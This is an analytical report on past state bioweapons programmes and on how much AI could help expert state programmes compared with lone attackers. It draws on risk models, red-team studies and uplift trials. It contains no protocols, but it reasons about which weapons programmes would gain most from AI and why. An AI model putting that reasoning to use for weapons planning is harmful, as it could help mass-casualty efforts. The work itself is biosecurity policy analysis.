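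Hymans also asked why the Soviet programme did so much better than the Iraqi one if the two had the same faults. He suggested that the sheer size and disorder of the Soviet system gave its scientists some protection from Moscow, whereas in Iraq nobody could hide from Saddam Hussein. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that the KGB and the Party were present in every Soviet facility, and that a few able directors had found ways around them. She also denied that freedom from interference is enough. Basson had plenty of it and, in her account, used it for personal gain. (A South African court acquitted him of all criminal charges in 2002.)

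Whether Project Coast failed depends on what one thinks it was for. Hymans thought its main task was to supply poisons for assassinations, and he noted that it did so.

Any outcome is easy to explain afterwards when there are only five cases and a long list of interacting causes. Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, would have liked a table comparing all the programmes on every factor. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley understandably feared that a table would oversimplify, but it is hard to say what evidence would count against her argument without something similar.

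Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claim about genetic engineering is also open to dispute. Smithson reports that the Soviet programme did turn some engineered strains into weapons, and that the economic collapse of 1991 halted the most ambitious projects before production began. Western scientists who visited Biopreparat's laboratories were amazed by what their hosts had achieved with often mediocre equipment. Much of this evidence comes from former insiders, who may overstate their own accomplishments. But if Smithson is right, lack of money explains part of what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes to bad organisation.

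Montgomery added that the Soviet programme had so many problems that it is a poor test of what genetic engineering could do for a competent one. In the same exchange, Lynn Eden wondered whether the argument would hold for new gene-editing tools. The same question applies to AI that might stand in for a missing specialist.

The known cases are also a biased sample. Outsiders learned the details of the Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes after defections, a lost war or a change of regime. A small, well-run programme that stayed secret would be missing from the published accounts.

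### When the Soviet money ran out

After the Soviet Union ended in 1991, the successor states cut or abolished funding for the old weapons institutes, and thousands of scientists lost their jobs or had too little work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons*. Those who stayed in research were poorly paid. The usual estimate of a mid-level Russian researcher's salary in the mid-1990s was $100 a month, according to the National Academies. The institute at Obolensk, one of Biopreparat's main research centres, lost 54% of its staff between 1990 and 1996, including 28% of its scientists with doctorates, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

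Western governments feared that other states would hire former Soviet bioweapons scientists. In 1992 the CIA director, Robert Gates, told Congress that he was particularly worried about weapons biologists whose skills had no civilian use. Iran recruited more aggressively than most other states. Andrew Weber, a Pentagon adviser, estimated that about 300 former Biopreparat scientists had emigrated from the former Soviet Union.

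The estimated 300 emigrants equal about 1% of Biopreparat's weapons staff. They could be a much larger share of the 1,000 to 2,000 pathogen experts, but the estimate does not show how many belonged to that group. Emigration also did not necessarily mean recruitment to another weapons programme, since many of those who left Russia went to better-equipped laboratories in the West. Alibek asserts in *Biohazard*, his memoir of 17 years in Biopreparat, that Soviet know-how had spread to "rogue regimes and terrorist groups", but he left in 1992 and could not have observed most of this himself. Few confirmed cases of former Soviet biologists working on another country's weapons have become public.

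If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel are right, a scientist hired alone would have helped a foreign programme less than governments feared. He would have left behind the colleagues who held the rest of the knowledge and had to start again with strangers in an unfamiliar laboratory. A group that moved together would have been far more valuable.

### Paying weapons scientists to do something else

In 1992 the United States, Japan, Russia and the European Communities agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. It offered scientists and engineers from all the Soviet weapons programmes, including nuclear ones, paid work on peaceful projects. From the mid-1990s the US government also supported four kinds of cooperative project at former biological weapons institutes. One kind was joint research between former weapons scientists and American partners, funded mostly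 through the ISTC and a similar centre in Ukraine. The US Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, set up to deal with leftover Soviet weapons, demolished the huge anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan and helped convert other sites to civilian use.

The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) found that the centre had made "a positive impact on international security". Its committee noted that the grants gave meaningful work to scientists who might otherwise have kept designing weapons or sold their expertise abroad. The grants plausibly helped, given how little these scientists earned. But the committee wrote only four years after the founding agreement, and nobody can observe what the scientists would have done without the money. The small number of known recruitments could mean that the programmes worked, that the danger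 was smaller than people thought, or that some recruitments went undetected.

Most non-proliferation programmes since the Soviet collapse have dealt with nuclear rather than biological dangers, according to *Russia Biological Overview*, a country profile from the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

Helping biologists to stay together carried a further risk. A grant that kept an experienced team in one institute made its members less likely to leave for Iran, but it also preserved the shared skill that a future Russian programme would need. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recommended re-employing researchers in groups, with close oversight to stop them from keeping the old structure under a new name. Foreign governments could attempt this only in the civilian institutes, since they had no access to Russia's military ones.

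Russia withdrew from the ISTC on its own initiative. Glenn Schweitzer, an American who had spent 27 months in Moscow helping to create the centre, recounts in *Containing Russia's nuclear firebirds* that in the summer of 2011 he received a copy of the diplomatic note announcing the withdrawal. The ISTC later moved to Astana, the capital of Kazakhstan.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that analysts still worry about other countries recruiting former Soviet weapons biologists. But a scientist who was 35 when the Soviet Union broke up is now about 70, so the knowledge of these scientists matters today mainly if they have passed it on. The younger staff at the institutes where they stayed were best placed to learn from them.

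## How does the danger differ from that of a lone terrorist?

Even the smaller state programmes of the past relied on teams of scientists working for years, whereas the attacker in most public warnings about AI is one person with a grievance and little training. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, quotes OpenAI's warning that its models were close to being able to "meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. A government's scientists need that kind of help much less, but they could do more with it.

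### Skill, money and time

Righetti defines a lone wolf as an individual, or a group of up to five, who acts without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He puts their budgets at $10,000 to $1 million. A world-class team, at the other end of his scale, has $100 million to $10 billion and probably state backing.

The budgets of governments and terrorists have overlapped. Righetti cites estimates by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that South Africa spent about $30 million on its biological weapons programme, Iraq about $80 million, the United States $700 million and the Soviet Union $35 billion. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. The figures may not all be in the same year's dollars, but a rich sect could evidently afford about what a small state programme cost.

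Aum also had scientists. It had tens of thousands of followers and recruited from among Japan's best students, according to the terrorism analyst Peter Bergen in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point. The sect tried several times to make biological agents such as anthrax, then gave up and turned to the nerve gas sarin, which it used to kill 13 people in the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Its failure to make biological weapons fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that money and qualified people are not enough without an organisation that lets them work together.

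Governments can also keep trying for longer. Righetti estimated how long a would-be attacker would persist, using bomb plots, past biological crimes and a survey, and checked the result against data on dieters and gym members. Of those who put in one month, he thinks about a third would continue to three months, 8% to a year and 4% to two years. The biosecurity experts and skilled forecasters he surveyed expected fewer to last, with about 1% still trying after two years. Iraq's government, by contrast, tried again five years after closing its first biological weapons institute.

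Righetti concludes that AI might have to help beginners a great deal to make much difference, because it would have to make success achievable for people who would otherwise quit after a few months. A state programme pays its staff to continue, so even small time savings on each experiment can add up over several years.

### Suppliers, motives and restraint

A lone attacker usually has to buy materials and equipment from strangers, and if he wants AI's help, he may need a company to provide it. Any of these suppliers might refuse him or report him. Guerra (2026) points out in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that stronger attackers are less dependent on others, because some can grow biological materials themselves and some have enough expertise to design dangerous pathogens without AI. A government can own its own collection of organisms, laboratory and factory.

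There are far more individuals than governments, but hardly any of them want to carry out a biological attack. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. People who do want to kill strangers generally use simpler methods. In 2016 Omar Mateen shot dead 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando without any training from a terrorist group. That was about ten times the death toll of the 2001 anthrax letters, which Bergen, following the FBI, attributes to a leading American biological weapons researcher.

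A government may want a biological weapon without wanting to use it soon. Iraq filled bombs and warheads with biological agents but did not use them in the 1991 Gulf War. CNAS (2024), a Washington research institute, judged that states were unlikely to mount large-scale biological attacks in the near term because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. A state that released a contagious disease could infect its own soldiers and citizens, and it has territory that the victim could strike in retaliation. A lone attacker may not care about these drawbacks.

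These reasons for restraint apply mainly to mass attacks. South Africa's Project Coast supplied poisons for assassinations, which carried little risk of an epidemic at home. Restraint also does nothing to prevent accidents. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's COVID-19 response, told Axios (*A convergence of biological risks*, 2026) that he worries most about "an accidental release from a deliberate program", rather than a government's decision to attack. Jha has since founded a company that aims to detect biological threats, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but such an accident has happened before, when anthrax leaked from a Soviet weapons facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* lists illicit weapons programmes among the documented sources of laboratory accidents, and warns that AI may increase the total risk by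 letting more people do advanced biological work.

### Easier to block, harder to deter

In August 2026 the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, published a report on AI-enabled biological attacks, with Guerra as lead author. Her team considered only disasters roughly ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic or worse, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). They sorted possible attackers into six profiles, from an individual or small group with few resources to a "near-peer" state, whose AI and life sciences are close to America's.

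The RAND team found a trade-off between blocking attackers and deterring them. Withholding information and materials can often stop a person with little training, but it mostly cannot stop a state programme or a well-funded group. Defenders therefore have to convince the leaders of such programmes and groups that an attack would fail or bring punishment. Ideologically driven groups outside government are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter. Because of this trade-off, RAND recommends nine overlapping defences, some to block attackers and others to deter them.

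A government's resources make it hard to block, but they also give it something to lose. It has its own laboratories and staff, along with cities, trade and an army that an enemy could hit. A small group has no territory to threaten, but without territory it has to buy or steal much of what it needs.

RAND's findings are about enormous disasters, though, which governments have the most reason to avoid. A government that poisons a single exile risks sanctions and expelled diplomats, and some governments have accepted those consequences. The findings therefore don't show that states are easy to deter from every use of biology or toxins.

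### GovAI's model of the lone attacker

Righetti tried to put numbers on the danger from lone wolves who might start an epidemic, which he defines as more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years from a disease that spreads between people. He multiplies six factors:

1. the number of people with the relevant education and enough money
2. the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory
3. the share of those who could also manage it in the real world, where suppliers or the police may stop them
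4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that a release grows into an epidemic
6. the number of deaths if it does

He then compares a baseline with a hypothetical future in which AI passes two tests. In a laboratory trial, it enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. It also helps people write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory.

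| Righetti's central estimates, worldwide | Laboratory biologists with doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a known virus: baseline, then with future AI | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| People per million who would try each year: baseline, then with future AI | 0.3, unchanged | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |

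Under these assumptions, future AI raises the chance that a lone wolf causes an epidemic from 0.15% a year to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 a year to 14,000. The estimate with AI is very uncertain. Its 90% range runs from 0.15%, the central estimate without AI, to nearly 13%. Six specialists and five "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, reviewed the work. Their own median estimate of the yearly chance was 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it.

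If the central estimates are multiplied together, about 70% of the added risk comes from the science and engineering graduates. In the model, AI doubles the biologists' ability, but there are few of them and they were already fairly able. The estimates also imply that, before help from future AI, two or three people worldwide try to make such a weapon each year, and nearly all of them lack a doctorate in laboratory biology.

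Righetti acknowledges that several of the inputs are little more than informed guesses. He rates the evidence as low for laboratory success, the share of people who would try, and the chance that a release becomes an epidemic. He also assumes that the average epidemic of this kind would kill 2.5 million people. The scenario's 10-point gain in laboratory success is another assumption. Chan and colleagues describe a trial of novices, using models from mid-2025, that found no significant gain of that sort.

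Righetti excluded state programmes and wrote that they need a separate analysis. He chose lone wolves partly because they are among the least able attackers today, so AI could help them the most. That is a good reason to study them, but his results cannot show that lone wolves are more dangerous than governments. He suggests treating his estimate as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI at that level of ability.

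His model would also need different factors to describe a government. It starts with millions of people and estimates how many would try, whereas a state programme is trying by definition. A model of a state programme would instead have to estimate how much AI improves the programme's weapons and whether a leader would order their use. The lone-wolf model has no separate factor for that order, because anyone in it who makes the virus has already decided to cause harm.

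### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 1,000 individuals want to make a biological weapon and that AI raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The expected number of successes rises from 0.01 to 0.10, an increase of 0.09. Suppose also that AI raises one state programme's chance of success from 20% to 25%, which adds 0.05.

The individuals add more expected successes than the programme only because there are 1,000 of them, even though each individual's chance grows tenfold and the programme's by only a quarter. The programme is still the more likely source of a working weapon, with 0.25 expected successes against 0.10 for all the individuals together. If a second government had a programme with the same gain, the two programmes would together add 0.10 expected successes, more than the 0.09 added by the individuals.

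A weapon also has to be released before it hurts anyone. The table adds invented figures for the chance of use and the number of deaths.

| What AI adds, on invented assumptions | 1,000 individuals | One state programme |
|---|---|---|
| Working weapons | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Attacks, if 80% of successful individuals and 2% of successful programmes use the weapon | 0.072 | 0.001 |
| Deaths, if an individual's attack kills 1,000 people and a government's kills 100,000 | 72 | 100 |
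| Deaths, if the government's chance of use is 1% instead of 2% | 72 | 50 |
| Deaths, if the government's chance of use is 2% and either attack starts an epidemic that kills 100,000 | 7,200 | 100 |

Changing the government's chance of use from 2% to 1%, a difference that no intelligence agency could measure, reverses the order. The type of weapon matters even more. Guerra notes that almost all modern bioterrorist attacks have involved agents such as anthrax or ricin, which do not pass from person to person. The number of deaths from such agents depends heavily on how much the attacker can make and deliver, which gives a government a great advantage. A contagious disease spreads by itself, so a small group that managed to release one might do as much damage as an army. Righetti's model covers only contagious diseases, which helps to explain why lone wolves look so dangerous in it.

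The example leaves out accidents. If a successful programme also had a 1% chance of an accidental release that killed 100,000 people, AI would add another 50 expected deaths on the programme's side, without any decision to attack. The example also counts only new successes, so it leaves out programmes that can already make weapons, which AI could help to make better ones or to make them sooner. Russia and North Korea may already have such programmes, if the US government is right about them.

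### Whom to worry about first

The case for putting novices first rests partly on their numbers and their lack of restraint. Governments have been able to kill on a large scale with biological weapons since at least the 1960s, and none has done so in that time. Nobody can expect the same restraint from every angry person with a science degree. The available safeguards also suit novices better, because an AI company's refusal may end a novice's attempt, while a government laboratory can turn to its own experts.

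Bergen accepts this case with reservations. Most of his article describes how badly American officials overestimated terrorists' ability to use weapons of mass destruction after 2001, but he concludes that AI and synthetic biology may now give terrorists that ability. He finds the warnings credible because they come from leaders of the AI industry rather than politicians. But those leaders have products to sell and regulations to influence, so their warnings need checking too.

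The case for putting states first is that only governments have made biological weapons capable of mass casualties, and that their staff are better placed to use AI. In August 2026 researchers at Stanford University reported that they had used AI to design 16 new viruses, which infect bacteria and not people. Guerra, who thinks AI cannot yet design viruses that infect humans, stresses that the work took elite scientists with excellent equipment and the resources to test hundreds of designs. A national institute is much more likely to have these than a lone terrorist. Governments also already have laboratories, and David Manheim, who runs a research organisation on long-term risks, told Axios that AI cannot get around the need to check some things physically.

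However, a state programme that can already produce traditional agents may not need anything AI could add, and its leaders may never use the weapons it makes. Prioritising states also leaves AI companies with less to do, because their refusals to help affect governments less than other actors.

AI companies have good reason to concentrate on novices, since that is where their safeguards can do the most. But governments may also gain from AI. How much they gain depends on what AI adds for people who are already skilled, which can't be worked out from a model of lone terrorists. Guerra told Axios for *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that AI's abilities in biology were advancing very fast but had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds. If so, there is still time to prepare for attacks by both states and lone terrorists.

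### Insiders, sponsors and scientists who leave

Some attackers would combine a government's resources with an individual's motives. In the autumn of 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress, and five people died. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who researched biological defence for the US government, was solely responsible. He died in 2008 before any trial, so no court has tested the evidence.

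If the FBI was right about Ivins, RAND's trade-off did not apply to him. He was hard to block because his employer had given him training and access to secure laboratories. He was also harder to deter than a government because he had no country to protect and could hope that others would be blamed. The letters contained phrases such as "Death to America", which pointed towards Islamist terrorists. Members of the Bush administration took the attack as a sign that terrorists were now using weapons of mass destruction.

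AI safeguards would have similar trouble with an insider. Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring. An AI company that reserved its models' most sensitive abilities for scientists at approved institutions might well have approved someone in Ivins's position. But a researcher with his experience would have needed little of the basic help that people worry AI could give novices.

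A state sponsor would hand a weapon, or the skill to make one, to a group outside its control. The Bush administration invaded Iraq partly because it feared that Saddam Hussein would do this for al-Qaeda, but he turned out not to have the weapons. Bergen observes that the war itself brought some of Saddam's former officials together with al-Qaeda in Iraq, which set off crude chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007. According to the CIA officer who led operations against the bombers, the blasts killed people but the chlorine did not.

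A state that sponsors an armed group gives up control over when and where the group attacks, but may still face retaliation if investigators trace the weapon. Sharing skills is easier to hide than sharing a weapon, and armed groups already teach each other to use AI. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher whose work Bergen cites, interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram and found that Islamic State members had trained its fighters in person to use AI. Boko Haram used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, but not for weapons of mass destruction.

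Scientists can also take their knowledge elsewhere. Pakistan dismissed the scientist Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood from its nuclear programme in 1999 because of his militant views. Before the September 2001 attacks, he met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan and showed him a sketch of how to build a nuclear bomb. Bergen points out that a sketch is a very long way from a bomb, and al-Qaeda never built one.

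A biologist who left a weapons programme without his colleagues would face a similar difficulty, as the Soviet weapons scientists who emigrated in the 1990s probably did. If AI can now supply part of what those colleagues knew, a single recruit would be worth more to a foreign programme today than in 1992.

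## What could AI add for scientists who are already expert?

A government's weapons scientists already know how to do research, but AI could still save them time at their desks, supply knowledge from fields they never studied, let the government manage with a smaller staff, and widen the range of molecules they can consider. Outsiders cannot observe this in a secret programme, so the best evidence comes from legitimate biology.

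Like Sandbrink, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) separates the danger of more people gaining risky abilities from that of sophisticated actors becoming more capable. In the Harvard study *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) ask whether biological design tools could extend what is technically possible for state programmes. More routine gains may well come before any such advance.

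### Time at the desk

Scientists spend much of their time reading papers, analysing data, planning experiments and writing reports. AI agents now do much of this quickly. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* described a project with PerturbAI and Scripps Research in which agents searched data from millions of brain cells for research leads. Some agents analysed how the cells had responded in experiments, others searched the scientific literature, and the system combined their findings.

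Nearly 2,000 agents did the work in 32 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026), a Chinese news report. PerturbAI estimated that people would have needed several months to a year. That estimate assumes people would do the tasks one after another, and no human team did the same work for comparison. Biologists who compared reports without knowing their origin preferred the large system's explanations to a single agent's 75% of the time. This shows that the explanations were persuasive, but they could still be wrong.

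*An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (Roberts, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) also reports analyses that took minutes instead of months, though human scientists still chose the questions. Its evidence of accuracy is somewhat better, because the system built a model that predicted survival in patients whose data the researchers had withheld.

Experts are well placed to use AI's help because they can tell good suggestions from bad ones. Chan and colleagues expect specialists to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, but rarely an entirely new ability.

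The main objection is that desk work is only part of biology. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where a computer can check a proposed answer at almost no cost. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and its result settles only part of the question. In the brain-cell project, for example, PerturbAI needed months to generate the data that the agents analysed in half an hour.

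If AI speeds up a share *p* of a project by a factor *s*, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*), a formula known as Amdahl's law. In a hypothetical project with four months of desk work and eight months of experiments, AI that makes the desk work ten times faster cuts the total from 12 months to 8.4. Even if AI made the desk work instantaneous, the project would still take eight months.

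The calculation assumes that the scientists still do all the experiments. If better analysis let them skip half, the project would take 4.4 months. An expert team might gain more from good advice about which experiments to do than from faster reading, but such advice is harder to evaluate because the team never sees the results of the experiments it skipped.

### Robots at the bench

Some laboratories are also automating the experiments. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that studies brewer's yeast. The system identifies a question, recommends experiments, assesses the results and revises its ideas, while a robot called Eve does the laboratory work. Ross King, the study's senior author, still wants people to set the priorities and interpret the wider significance of the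 results. He and a co-author expect autonomous AI to assist scientists for now rather than replace them.

In October 2026, Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* reported a similar link between AI agents and laboratory robots, which the company used to find molecules that bind to cancer targets. Other systems automate much less than their names suggest. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), Google's Co-Scientist proposed drug candidates for a type of leukaemia, but human experts prioritised and guided the laboratory tests.

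The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, makes new materials, such as those for batteries. It works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026). But a jammed rack or a spilled sample can stop the work until a graduate student wakes up and logs in. In a 2023 paper, the laboratory's team reported making dozens of new materials within days. The journal corrected the paper after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new.

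A secret programme would have no such outsiders. It could not publish its results for rival groups to check, and its own scientists might be afraid to point out mistakes, so faster experiments would also produce errors faster.

According to *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), the tacit knowledge and judgement of people with long laboratory experience can help to weed out weak proposals before anyone spends money on testing them. An established state programme has such people, unlike a group of beginners with the same AI.

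### The missing specialist

Biological research often needs specialists in several fields, and a small country may have nobody trained in one of them. Training a specialist takes years, and recruiting one from abroad risks exposing the programme. An AI model that could answer questions in the missing field would therefore help a government with few scientists more than one with several national institutes.

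Computing is the clearest example of where AI could help an expert. Many design tools require users to write code, prepare data in the right form and interpret technical output, which a good laboratory biologist may not know how to do. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, says that general-purpose agents can help with all of this. They can lower the barrier without advancing biology, by making existing tools usable for more people. The brief adds that an agent and a biological tool together may have abilities that separate tests would miss. Most evaluations test individual tools, as Bengio and colleagues note, so it is unclear whether they overstate or understate the risk.

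There are signs that AI can also bridge gaps in laboratory skills. Chan and colleagues cite a system that helped junior researchers plan gene-editing experiments, which they then carried out successfully. They also suggest that experts can use AI to work in neighbouring fields. But Anthropic judged in June 2026 that its Claude Mythos 5 model could not yet replace the very best specialists in most areas, though it could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams. That September, Anthropic found that the next version also fell short of replacing rare experts.

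A team without a specialist also has nobody to check what the AI says about that specialism. This is the biggest weakness of the argument, because AI advice is hardest to check where a programme needs it most. Specialists have usually made many of the mistakes in their field and recognise when a colleague is about to make one. A newcomer may follow a plausible but wrong answer for weeks.

Using several AI agents to check one another is of limited help. Bengio and colleagues warn that agents built on the same model may fail in the same way, although there is little evidence yet from systems in use. Human specialists who trained in different places are less likely to miss the same errors.

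Some of the skill in weapons work has never been written down. Kathleen Vogel, whose research on the Soviet programme stressed the importance of experience, has also studied AI as a tool for intelligence analysts. She argues that AI works with information that people can quantify or codify, and is of no use for evaluating the tacit side of weapons work. A weapons programme would presumably have some of the same difficulty using AI. But AI models can now give advice that people once got only from experienced colleagues, so the amount of knowledge that is out of reach may be shrinking.

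### Fewer people who know

Every member of a secret programme could defect. If AI let 50 people do the work of 100, the state would have fewer possible defectors to watch and fewer people to pay. A Frontier Model Forum brief makes a related point, warning that sophisticated states may want agents that coordinate complex work while reducing bottlenecks and opportunities for detection. The brief does not explain how agents would reduce either, and it is based on conversations with experts, not measurements of a state programme.

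The number of staff could affect the risk of a leak. Suppose, as an invented example, that each person who knows the secret has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. If *n* people know it, the chance that at least one of them reveals it that year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| People who know | Chance that at least one talks within a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% |
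| 100 | 10% |
| 50 | 5% |

Using AI to reduce staff would do much more to hide a very large programme than a small one. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), count about two dozen countries that have had organised programmes since the start of the twentieth century. Most of these programmes employed fewer than 100 people. They also think that intelligence agencies are largely unable to detect small programmes. If so, AI would add little secrecy to a typical programme.

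AI can most easily replace people who read, calculate and write. The huge Soviet programme also employed many engineers and technicians for physical work that a chatbot cannot do, such as maintaining ventilation systems. A government that wanted weapons in bulk would still need a large part of its workforce, along with buildings that satellites can photograph.

Using AI may also let more people find out about a secret weapons programme. A foreign AI company can keep records of what its customers ask. A government that runs a model on its own computers avoids this, but it needs engineers to maintain the system, and some of them may work out what it is for.

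Teams kept apart for secrecy cannot learn from one another. AI might also reduce this problem, since a system with access to everyone's work could pass on useful findings without the teams meeting. However, a spy who got into that system could learn about the whole programme at once, which separating the teams was meant to prevent.

### More designs than anyone can test

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which living things mostly use 20 kinds, so there are 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible proteins just 100 amino acids long. Evolution has produced a minute fraction of them, and human designers even fewer. Biological design tools now let drug researchers consider candidates that nobody would have thought of.

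Most of AI's other benefits help a programme do familiar things faster or with fewer people, whereas design tools might let it do something new. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues pay these tools so much attention for that reason. They argue that if AI-designed weapons suited governments' purposes better than past ones did, one reason for restraint would weaken.

Bengio and colleagues report that AI-generated designs often fail to function as intended, but testing a batch of them is still much faster than creating designs by hand. The tools therefore speed up research, but testing replaces design as the bottleneck, which gives an advantage to programmes with large laboratories.

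Success with one kind of design also does little to predict success with the next. Chan and colleagues treat predicting what a molecule does, designing a working molecule, and making a whole living organism as separate achievements. Making an organism with harmful properties would be a further step, so an AI-designed protein is poor evidence that anybody can design a weapon.

Cross and Carus make the more basic objection that governments have mostly avoided biological weapons because the weapons have little military value, and that recent science has not changed this. The number of countries suspected of having a programme has not risen, despite great advances in biology.

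That evidence is weaker than it looks, because Cross and Carus themselves believe that small programmes mostly go undetected. They also wrote in 2025, before several of the advances described here. But their history describes how influential scientists persuaded several governments to start programmes with only vague ideas about their military use. An ambitious adviser might do the same today with impressive AI-generated designs, even if none of them would work.

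### Rich and poor programmes

Extra help makes a difference only if it relieves whatever is holding a programme back, which economists call the binding constraint. For example, a laboratory that can do only two experiments a month gains little from a list of 10,000 good ideas.

| Possible constraint | Programme with plenty of money and scientists | Programme with little of either | What AI could change |
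|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge | Mostly available | Often missing | A good deal, if someone can check the answers |
| Experiments and testing | Slow even in good laboratories | Slow, with few laboratories | Something, mainly where robots are available |
| Equipment and materials | Can buy or make most of them | Depends on suppliers | Very little |
| Management | Many separate units | A few key people who may fall from favour | Little |
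| Military purpose | Other weapons may do the job better | Fewer alternatives, but also more to lose from exposure | Possibly something, if new designs work |

Lack of knowledge rarely limits a rich programme. Testing is more likely to hold it back, followed by management and by armed forces that may not want the weapons. Such a programme would gain most from AI that chose better experiments or ran them automatically, and it could afford the robots and the technicians to maintain them.

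A poor programme might gain more from the same model at first, because it lacks more of the expertise the model could supply. But the gain could run out quickly, because the programme would still need a working laboratory, reliable equipment and materials that foreign suppliers might refuse to sell. Companies that do experiments for paying clients could in theory fill part of the gap, but each is another outsider who might ask what the work is for.

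Aum Shinrikyo's failure showed that money does not determine which group a programme belongs to. Cross and Carus quote a Cambridge researcher who says the effect of AI depends partly on a group's "absorptive capacity", its ability to put new knowledge to use. Officials who cannot tell whether their own scientists are exaggerating will not be much better at judging a model's advice. AI will also not stop frightened employees from reporting failed experiments as successes.

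The largest gain may therefore go to mid-level programmes that have decent laboratories and competent biologists but lack one or two specialisms. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite a similar judgement made in 2024 by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation. It expected "somewhat capable groups", with some scientific background but no frontier expertise, to gain most from AI in the near term. The judgement concerned groups outside government, but the description would also fit a modest state programme.

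Which programmes gain most from AI could change. In 2024 AI mainly provided knowledge, which helps those who lack it. The yeast laboratory in Sweden and Google's robots can also do the laboratory work for at least some kinds of experiment. If such laboratories become reliable, testing will hold back rich programmes less than it does now, while poor programmes may be unable to buy the machines.

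## What do experiments and company tests show about expert users?

A trial could measure how much AI helps weapons scientists by giving it to half of a group and comparing their work with the other half's, but no government is likely to publish one. Researchers have instead tested amateurs, students and a few professional biologists, and AI companies have asked specialists to rate their models.

### The first trials, in 2024

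In January 2024 OpenAI reported a study of 50 experts with doctorates and professional laboratory experience in biology, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in the subject. They answered written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group used only the internet, while the other half also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher than students without it. In a sample this small, differences of that size could be due to chance, and Chan and colleagues call the effect mild at most. The experts gained more than the students, but with only about 25 people in each comparison group, this is only weak evidence that GPT-4 helps experts more.

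The same month, the RAND Corporation published a red-team exercise, in which people play the part of an attacker. Small teams spent up to seven weeks planning a hypothetical biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. Specialists who didn't know which teams had used AI rated how viable the plans were and found no statistically significant difference between the two groups.

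Both studies used models from 2023 and assessed only written work. They are now useful mainly as examples of trial design, since current models are far more capable.

### Beginners at the bench and at the computer

In the summer of 2025, researchers ran a much larger trial than the Los Alamos one. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the AI models of the time or only the internet for laboratory tasks modelled on part of a virology workflow. About 5% of the people with AI finished the core tasks, against about 7% of those without. Chan and colleagues note that the AI users made modestly more progress on the intermediate steps. But only four or five people in each group finished, too few for the trial to detect anything except a very large effect on completion.

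A 2026 study tested novices on eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks done entirely at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI outscored experts working without it. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices apparently did not make full use of the models.

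Together, the two studies suggest that AI helps beginners a great deal with desk work and much less with laboratory work. Chan and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the wider literature, though they also cite an analysis arguing that such trials understate the risk because people exaggerate how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. The desk result may matter more for a government, which already employs people who can do the laboratory work, but the beginners' gains in desk work are a poor guide to what those people would gain.

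### A test on which models beat virologists

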